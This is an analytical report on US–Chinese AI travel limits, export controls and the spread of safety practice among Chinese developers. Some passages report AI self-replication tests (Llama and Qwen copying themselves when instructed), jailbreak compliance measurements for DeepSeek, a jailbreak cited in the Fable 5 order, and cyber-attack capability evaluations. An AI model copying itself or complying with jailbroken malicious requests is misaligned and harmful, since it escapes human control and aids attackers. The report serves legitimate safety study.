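Accounts of Bloomberg's May report also differ on what researchers have to do. According to The Next Web, engineers hand their passports to their employers, sometimes under company policy and sometimes under government guidance. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, mentions only approval by the "relevant authorities". The difference could matter a lot to someone invited to a workshop at short notice, because an employer that holds her passport can stop the trip even if officials don't object.

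Nobody outside the system seems to know how officials choose whom to restrict, and Nusca says it is unclear whether they go by seniority or role. Needing approval differs from an exit ban, an official order that stops a person from leaving, and Newtalk reports that some of the people affected can still travel. It is unclear whether the family rule applies to everyone on the list. Bloomberg's sources expect Beijing to add more people over time. The Next Web refers to several thousand researchers but gives no source for that number.

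All of this depends on what a fairly small number of people told reporters. The Ukrainian, Taiwanese and Korean articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting and don't independently confirm it. The treatment of Manus, a start-up founded in China and based in Singapore, offers some support for the reports. Meta bought it for $2 billion, and in April 2026 Beijing told Meta to undo the purchase. Chinese officials also barred the company's co-founders from leaving China, according to Nusca. The Japanese trade-control body CISTEC (2026) dates the reported ban on the chief executive to March. Beijing was evidently willing to stop people at a private AI company from leaving the country. But the Manus founders were selling a company to an American rival, which is very different from an engineer presenting a safety test.

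### The exit rules of September 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, published a 19-article regulation on leaving and entering the country on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Xinhua carried the official text, and Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates the first seven articles. One paragraph of Article 4 matters most for AI. Officials can use it against someone who meets three conditions:

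1. The person is a Chinese citizen.
2. The person has broken rules on export control, technology imports and exports, or similar matters.
3. The violation may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

The commerce ministry and other State Council departments decide on technology exit bans, and the article doesn't require a court order. It sets no length for these bans, though two other kinds of exit ban in the same article last from six months to three years.

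Under Article 6, officials must normally give the person the reasons in writing and explain how to challenge the decision. They can skip this if telling them might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer could first learn about her ban at the airport.

The ban is a penalty for a violation, which need not involve travel. For example, an engineer in Beijing might explain to a colleague in Singapore, over a video call, how her team trains a model to resist jailbreaks. If that method were on China's list of restricted technology exports and she had no licence, the ministry could bar her from leaving the country. This regulation would not require a colleague who had broken no rule to get permission before flying to Singapore. 宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, likewise find no new general requirement for approval to leave.

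The approvals that Bloomberg described must therefore rest on something else, perhaps unpublished instructions, employment contracts or older laws. China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already let State Council departments stop citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security or interests. That power doesn't require a prior violation, so it could have covered the Manus founders, whose ban came months before the new rules. CISTEC thinks the 2026 regulation gives a clear legal basis for stopping people who may threaten national security, even if they haven't broken export rules. That reading seems broader than the technology paragraph, which requires a violation first.

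China's immigration administration denies that the rules restrict ordinary travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore worries more about how officials will interpret them. He told AFP that outsiders will learn how Beijing uses its "wide remit" only once there are cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). No ban on an AI researcher under the technology paragraph seems to have become public since September, but officials can keep such bans quiet, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

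Article 3 could affect scientific meetings more directly. Immigration officers checking why someone is travelling can ask for documents and electronic data, and anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. The fine for a false letter is up to 10,000 yuan for an individual and up to 50,000 for an organisation. Honest organisers have little to fear from the fines, but a researcher with unreleased test results on a laptop might still prefer not to be questioned about it.

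### The rules on sending staff abroad

The other regulation covers outbound investment. The State Council published it on 1 June 2026, less than a week after Bloomberg's report on approvals, and it took effect a month later. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* translates the main articles. Under Article 13, investors may not transfer banned technology to another country by sending technical staff, arranging for people to work there, giving technical guidance or organising training. They need permission to transfer restricted technology in these ways. "Investors" include companies, other organisations and individuals resident in China.

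Article 13 applies only to people and organisations that are investing abroad. If Alibaba opened a laboratory in Singapore and sent an engineer to teach its staff a restricted training method, the company would need permission. Article 13 would not cover a Tsinghua professor who gave a talk on the same method, though other export rules could apply to what she said. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* cites the regulation and the reported travel limits as evidence that Beijing treats engineers as strategic assets. That is a reasonable description of Beijing's attitude, but the regulation doesn't control who may attend a conference.

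The rule could have a large effect on companies. The accounting firm EY (2026) points out that a company can break it without shipping any equipment or software, by sending staff or giving advice. EY expects far-reaching effects on AI firms, including on how they license technology within their own groups. Chinese engineers can work with Western colleagues every day in foreign offices, so a company that became cautious about those offices might cut off more tacit knowledge than one that kept its staff away from a few conferences. Some of that knowledge would concern safety, because an engineer who teaches a team to train a model will usually also teach the team how to stop the model from answering dangerous questions.

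The commerce ministry and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, are mainly responsible for supervising investment abroad. The commission's detailed measures, which took effect on 1 December, deal largely with approving, registering and reporting investments, according to *护航对外投资高质量发展，新办法12月1日起施行* (2026), an article from the overseas edition of People's Daily. Investors must also report when a foreign country demands their technology or data.

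### Who moves, and who stays

The New York Times reported in October 2026 that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite journey. The Straits Times carried the article as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The first number counts Chinese researchers who were working in the United States in 2025, whenever they had arrived, so the ratio does not compare how many people moved in each direction that year. The second number is less clear. It most likely counts foreign researchers in China and leaves out Chinese scientists who went home, since the article is about China's trouble recruiting foreigners.

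A ratio like this can hide a large change in the direction of migration. Suppose there were 3,000 Chinese AI researchers in the United States and 100 American ones in China. If 200 of the Chinese researchers went home the next year and 100 others arrived, the ratio would only fall from 30 to 29, even though twice as many had left as arrived.

A Carnegie Endowment study gives better evidence on whether Chinese researchers stay in the United States. It followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still worked there in 2025. Most therefore stayed through the China Initiative and the pandemic. But the study covered only people who already had good jobs in the United States, so it can't show how many younger researchers decided not to come.

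The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, but it doesn't explain how it got this figure or say how much of the drop involves China. If the figure is roughly right, American laboratories still have many Chinese researchers mainly because earlier arrivals stayed.

Scientists' return to China matters more for the spread of safety practice into Chinese companies, because those who return often keep working with American colleagues. Travel limits could discourage them from returning. The Australian Institute of International Affairs warns that researchers who go back may lose the freedom to leave again. According to Bloomberg, as summarised by InternetUA, people already in China may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or go. A young researcher who wants to work with foreign colleagues has a reason to leave before she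 is considered important enough to restrict.

Neither effect shows up in the data yet, and some senior people have gone back. The Institute mentions Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a well-funded institute in Beijing. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, so the Institute is wrong to say that nobody has publicly reported a high-profile move from a Western AI company to a Chinese one. Moves like these can bring a Chinese company years of experience with how an American one tests and releases models. Both men moved before Bloomberg reported the approvals, so they don't show whether people in their position would still go.

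### Company engineers and academic safety researchers

The new limits reportedly apply to people at companies whose work Beijing considers strategically important. None of the reports suggests that officials singled out safety researchers. But founders and senior engineers are the people most likely to need permission to travel, and the ones a foreign colleague would most want to ask about safety practice. At an AI company, the founder may decide whether to delay a release, and a senior engineer may decide which test results are worrying enough to show the founder.

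University researchers have faced travel controls for longer than company researchers. Chinese academics have still taken part in safety meetings abroad, including those in Venice and Singapore, but they may not know how a company handles a failed test.

Some experts expect the opposite pattern, in which leading researchers can still travel but everyone else finds it harder. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst named Li, at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, who expects to lose contact with students and mid-career engineers. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. This prediction fits American visa policy, which makes long stays hard for many students, but it fits the Chinese approvals less well, because a junior engineer may be free to travel when her boss is not. Together, the two countries' restrictions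 may make mid-level company engineers the easiest people to meet at a conference. These engineers know how the tests work in practice, even if they can't change company policy.

### Have safety meetings lost Chinese participants?

No organiser of an AI safety meeting seems to have said publicly that a Chinese participant stayed away because officials refused permission to travel. The Singapore meeting of 18–19 May 2026 is the most useful case because it took place a week before Bloomberg reported the approvals, which had probably already begun by then. Of the two companies Bloomberg named, Alibaba had staff among the contributors and DeepSeek did not.

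The case is decent evidence that the limits hadn't cut Alibaba off from safety work abroad. It doesn't show that Alibaba's staff got permission to travel, because a person can contribute to an agenda without travelling, and Alibaba may have sent someone too junior to need approval. It also provides very little evidence about DeepSeek, whose staff may have lacked permission or simply not been interested.

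Conference attendance is even less clear evidence. German visa refusals may explain the missing Chinese participants at IJCAI, and any Chinese absences from NeurIPS in Sydney could reflect Chinese scientific bodies' objections to the conference as well as travel limits. People whose government has refused them permission to travel also have good reason to give a foreign organiser another excuse. Organisers could learn more by comparing, before and after early 2026, how often the same companies' staff attended in person, joined by video or declined.

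Chinese researchers can attend meetings in China without travelling abroad. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Shanghai in 2025, and China has introduced a visa for foreign scientists, according to The Straits Times. Some Americans may be nervous about going. Chong points to Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in Yunnan in June 2026. The Chinese government says he was suspected of breaking Chinese law, while the US government says China held him improperly. An engineer attending a safety workshop is in a very different position, but a cautious employer might still advise her to join by video.

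## What export controls do to shared chips, models and code

An American engineer who joins a workshop in Shanghai by video might need an export licence, because US export law covers know-how as well as goods. Explaining a secret chip design over the call can count as an export. She wouldn't need a licence to explain work she had already published. Because of that exemption, papers and open code still pass freely between the two countries, while the best chips do not.

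### The chip rules

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, first broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has since expanded the rules, though not steadily, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. Exporters need a licence to send China chips above a performance threshold, or much of the equipment for making them.

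The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The 2022 rule set a computing performance threshold of 4,800, but it restricted only chips that could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia made the H800, which DeepSeek used to train R1, by slowing that connection and leaving most of the H100's computing speed intact. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, so the H800 was restricted too.

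Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already provide more than this have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US.

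The November rule loosened one control, on exporting some models' weights (their trained parameters). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created an export category for these weights in January 2025. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule, and BIS has now formally repealed most of it, including the category for weights.

### What a Chinese university can run

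There seems to be no public count of Chinese universities' computing power, so it is hard to measure how export controls affect their safety research. But the hardware this research needs can be roughly estimated. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. A doctoral student in Wuhan can try jailbreaks on a model of that size without any chip that the United States restricts.

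R1 is too large for a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and the server holds 640. A university group would need a second server just to load the model. It could compress R1 to fit on one, but a compressed model may refuse different questions from the original, so the group would no longer be testing quite the model that the public uses. The group can get R1's answers from DeepSeek's online service, but it needs the chips to study what happens inside the model or to retrain it.

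Chip controls should therefore do the least damage to simple safety tests and the most to research on the internal workings of large models. They also force Chinese developers that are short of chips to choose between running another round of safety tests and training their next model.

A university group that rents 32 chips in Singapore is far below the new remote-access threshold, but BIS may count what a data centre provides to all its Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster lists the counting method as an issue for companies to raise with BIS. A data centre close to the limit might turn away a small customer to be safe. For direct chip purchases, a research centre at Fudan University expected any exemption for research institutions to come with strict conditions, including proof of the source of the buyer's money and of a business record before October 2022.

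### When teaching counts as exporting

Exports can also happen inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* warns the lab's scientists that a demonstration, a spoken briefing or a site visit can count as a release. Permanent residents of the US are exempt, according to an archived Commerce Department page, *Deemed Exports*. A chip designer in California might therefore need a licence to show an unpublished design to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, but not to one with a green card.

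Universities avoid most of these controls. A professor can teach controlled technology in a catalogue course, whoever is enrolled, according to Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*. Published technology and software generally fall outside the rules, and Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists journal articles, open conferences and unrestricted websites among the ways to publish. Some work is exempt before it appears in print. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) exempts technology that comes out of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also counts work as published when someone submits it to foreign co-authors, reviewers or the organisers of an open conference with the aim of getting it published.

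A professor in Pittsburgh can send a colleague in Beijing a draft paper on jailbreaks, and the code they plan to release with it, before the paper is published.

The exemption doesn't cover hardware or controlled technology that someone provides for the research. If Nvidia gives the professor confidential details of a chip, she can't pass them to a Chinese student just because they will publish the results together. Nor does the exemption cover a method that a company means to keep secret, because it requires an intent to publish. Much ordinary software can go to China without a licence even if it is secret, but the company's lawyers have to check.

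The law therefore least restricts the knowledge that already spreads most easily. An American engineer can freely discuss her company's published safety test with a Chinese visitor. If he asks how the company decides which failures should delay a release, she may have to consult a lawyer before answering, and many engineers would probably avoid the question.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026 the US government used these powers on two finished AI models. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), it was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers to be sure of complying.

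Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that someone had found a jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could do the same and that no provider can stop every jailbreak. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose in the dispute, and the government didn't publish its evidence.

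Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June. His letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says Anthropic no longer needs a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export".

The episode was short, but it showed that Washington can control a model without a standing category for model weights. It also showed that a rule based on nationality can hinder safety work. If Anthropic's understanding was right, the government was worried about a flaw in the model's safeguards, and its order barred any foreign staff who might have helped fix it. A longer order of this kind could damage the shared research base more than the loss of many joint papers, because so many researchers at American AI companies come from China.

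### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit laboratory that publishes papers and releases open models. It has also been one of the main Chinese hosts for talks on AI safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke by video at the safety forum of its annual conference in June 2023, and BAAI helped convene the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024.

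A year later, on 25 March 2025, the US put the Academy on the Entity List. BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) announced 80 additions from several countries that day. In the Federal Register notice, the US said that the Academy and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and accused them of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence.

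The Academy said it was "shocked" that the US had listed a private non-profit institution, and that the decision had no factual basis (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). It also pointed out that its research was public and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Neither point really answers the accusation. A laboratory can publish most of its work and still build something for the army, and "private" is a questionable description because the Beijing city government helped set up the Academy. But the US hasn't published any evidence that would let outsiders judge the case.

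The committee of US agencies that maintains the list adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single agency can block the Academy's removal.

While the listing stands, the general rules leave Americans with roughly these options:

| Dealing with the Academy | Under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Read its papers or download its open models | Allowed |
| Review its submission to NeurIPS | Allowed |
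| Speak at its conference about published work | Allowed |
| Write a joint paper for open publication | Generally allowed |
| Show a visiting employee a company's unpublished code | May need a licence |
| Send it a server or a company's unpublished code | Needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse |

Most of what a safety researcher would want to do is still legal, though NSF's funding ban is a separate obstacle. But few professors will study the differences between these rows. A university lawyer who sees the words "Entity List" may advise against all six, so a listing can end a joint safety project that it doesn't prohibit.

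Zhipu, like the Academy, is a listed organisation with a record on safety. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the US added it to the Entity List the following January (Federal Register, 2025). Nothing suggests that the US listed Zhipu because of the commitments, but other Chinese companies may have noticed that signing them didn't protect it.

The list's restrictions could soon apply to more companies. In September 2025 BIS extended them to firms at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. If it lapses, an American who wants to send something to an unlisted Chinese start-up will have to find out who owns the company.

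### Blocked accounts and copied answers

American companies have added restrictions of their own. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers who connected their software to its models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority-Chinese-owned companies from using its services, wherever they operate. A safety researcher in Shanghai has no approved way to test whether Claude refuses a question that her own model answers. The blocks are incomplete, since DeepSeek managed to compare R1's safety with GPT-4o's, but a university may not want its staff to publish results from an unauthorized account.

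The companies' main commercial worry is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, so it is especially attractive to a company that can't buy enough chips.

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised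 "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*).

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but its comparison is weaker because DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly lets others train on the model's outputs, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build a competitor. The dispute is over whether the Chinese companies broke those terms, and on what scale. The ministry called the accusations groundless but didn't otherwise address either question.

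Distillation is a kind of shared research base, though not one both sides agreed to. It probably passes on much more capability than safety. A developer that trains a model on a million of an American model's answers about mathematics and programming makes it better at both, but the model learns almost nothing about when the American model refuses. To copy the refusals, the developer would have to ask thousands of questions about nerve agents and explosives, which are the questions most likely to get its accounts closed.

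Defences against distillation also hinder honest research. An American company can check customers' identities more strictly, or hide the reasoning its model writes before answering. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder to copy, but also prevents outside researchers in either country from checking it for signs of deception.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls of its own in a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says that companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or of AI agents that serve defence, vital infrastructure or core government work. They could export restricted technologies, such as the design of certain AI chips, with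 a licence.

China's draft AI export controls would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover putting a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

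The Chinese draft's exemption covers only what is "already" public. Open models are secret until they are released, so the exemption protects R1, which anyone can download, better than it protects DeepSeek's next model. US law exempts research that scientists intend to publish, which leaves the decision to publish with them. The Chinese draft seems to let officials review work before its release.

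Events since October fit that reading. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out, without waiting for the final list. Six days later, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Both completed registration quickly, so it wasn't a serious obstacle for them, but it gives Beijing a record of who plans to release what and a convenient point at which to block a release.

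The ministry took comments until 15 November and doesn't appear to have published a final list by 5 December.

The draft could directly affect safety testing. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The aim is reasonable, and an American official might well want the same. But a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid has to include realistic attacks, so a Chinese laboratory might need a licence to share an unpublished test of this kind with Americans. The new incident channel between the two governments may one day depend on comparing the results of such tests.

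### Open models

Open-weight models have been the least disrupted of the resources that US and Chinese AI researchers share. Zhipu, now Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.3 in October 2026 despite being on the Entity List, and Amazon released an American open model, Ergo, on 1 December. Neither government can recall a model once people around the world have copied it. They can only block future releases. If they did, researchers would notice within a year or so, as the models they had already downloaded became outdated.

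Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights. It had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max while releasing smaller models, so the launch is weaker evidence of a retreat from open release than some people think. It would be more worrying if Alibaba stopped releasing the smaller models, which are the ones most university researchers can run. A more serious sign is that Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, as Reuters reported in July.

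Researchers in both countries use these models to test each other's work. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether an American open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and a Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, could copy themselves without human help, which would cross one of the IDAIS red lines. Without asking either company, they gave each model tools for running commands on a computer and told it to copy itself. Llama produced a working copy in half of the trials and Qwen in 90%. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because it is much easier for a model to copy itself on a machine it already controls than to escape to another one.

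The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran a similar test on DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, the safest DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anyone with enough chips can download the same model and repeat the test, which is useful because readers might reasonably discount findings from a government that wants the world to buy American AI.

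A team at Fudan can't do the same with Fable 5, because it can't download the model and has no approved way to send it questions. Simon and Wagner expect separation to leave Americans knowing less about Chinese research than the Chinese know about American research. The reverse is true of the models themselves, at least while Chinese companies keep releasing their weights and the leading American companies don't.

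## How far safety practice has spread among Chinese developers

Outsiders can test open Chinese models themselves, but they will find it much harder to learn what the developers did before release. A published safety framework shows that a company knows about a practice and wants to be seen supporting it. Showing that the company follows the practice requires stronger evidence, such as a test result that outsiders can check or a model that the company held back.

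### From promises to frameworks

Chinese developers began by signing safety commitments. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and seventeen companies signed the domestic version that December. A newer set of Chinese commitments calls for companies to do more to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the wording is so loose that almost any test would satisfy it.

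In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for AI models. Yellow lines are early warnings that should lead a developer to add safeguards and oversight. At a red line, the developer may have to stop developing a model or keep it from the public. A model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The second edition, from July 2026, has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, mass manipulation and loss of control.

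Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested leading models in seven areas of risk for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February under the same title. The laboratory was surveying the field, though, and the reports don't show that any company made a release depend on the results.

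A commercial developer joined the effort in November 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapted the Shanghai framework to open-weight models. Five of the contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.ai. Their main argument is that a developer can't monitor or recall a model that people have downloaded, so an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They sort models into three zones:

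| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the weights in full |
| Yellow | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted researchers or the company's own servers |
| Red | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

Z.ai seems to have followed the yellow procedure with GLM-5.3. The company says it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then gave more people access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Although self-reported, this is better evidence of practice than the framework is.

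The framework consists of recommendations to developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to anything. Tse and colleagues want developers to set thresholds by "holistic judgment", weighing what a model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could cope. Two companies could follow this advice in good faith and put the same model in different zones. The framework also doesn't name anyone at Z.ai who would make the decision.

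### What the graders found

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies' safety practices twice a year. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for FLI's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows each company's overall grade in the last two editions and three of its six subject grades in the newer one.

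| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | F |
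| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which covers the tests a company runs or commissions for dangerous abilities. Z.ai and Alibaba did fairly well on current harms, a category that includes benchmarks outsiders can run on a released model, and scored higher there than both Meta and xAI. The reviewers also found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

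None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework by June. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had counted at least twelve companies worldwide with one, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Z.ai's case is the most awkward because it was among the Seoul signatories, which had promised to publish frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. The document that Z.ai wrote with Concordia came 21 months after that deadline and is only a partial framework.

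The index is open to reasonable objections. Companies get credit for joining Western initiatives such as the EU's code of practice, and for answering FLI's own survey, which Z.ai did but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Only one of the seven reviewers works in China. The reviewers also choose their own weights, and FLI added two indicators between editions, so DeepSeek's fall from D to F may not mean that its practices got worse. But the missing frameworks are missing regardless of how reviewers score the companies.

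The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) shows a clear gap between the top three American companies and the rest, which include Meta and xAI as well as the Chinese developers. FLI also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach red lines. American and Chinese practice could grow more alike because American companies are promising less.

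### Independent tests

In the best recent test of a Chinese model, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 within days of its launch in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

In one test, K3 had to exploit 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32%, including credit for partial progress, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

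The agencies also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to break into.

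Most of these findings are about ability. The one about safety practice is that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. That is a bad result for Moonshot, but it doesn't show that American models would have refused, because the agencies had turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The agencies call the assessment preliminary, and they based K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark.

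CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test, in which DeepSeek's models did far worse than American ones, is a better comparison of safeguards. But a developer can train its model against a well-known jailbreak, so the American models might do less well against an unfamiliar one. CAISI also has political interests. When it evaluated an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it compared models on a "CCP alignment score", which has little to do with whether they would help an attacker.

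Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, reports that a major state-linked Chinese think tank tested coding models and concluded that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The think tank had no obvious reason to make American AI look good, so its result makes CAISI's more believable.

Concordia AI has tracked the trend since 2025. Its first monitoring report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, assessed models from 15 American, Chinese and other developers for risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk scores, while scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen rose and then fell. In May 2026, Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving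 but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

Those findings can all be true, since a more capable model can pose more risk than its predecessor even if it refuses more dangerous requests. Some of the August jump may also come from new tests, because Concordia had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July. Concordia now writes guidance with Z.ai, so it is closer to the industry than an ideal monitor would be.

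### How Moonshot trimmed Kimi's hacking skills

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the clearest example of a Chinese company making a model less dangerous and publishing a measurement of the effect. Before the release in October 2026, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it to do so. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the skill to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

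Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, using the source code and a short hint. A task counted as solved if the model achieved arbitrary code execution. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores of 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on the same test.

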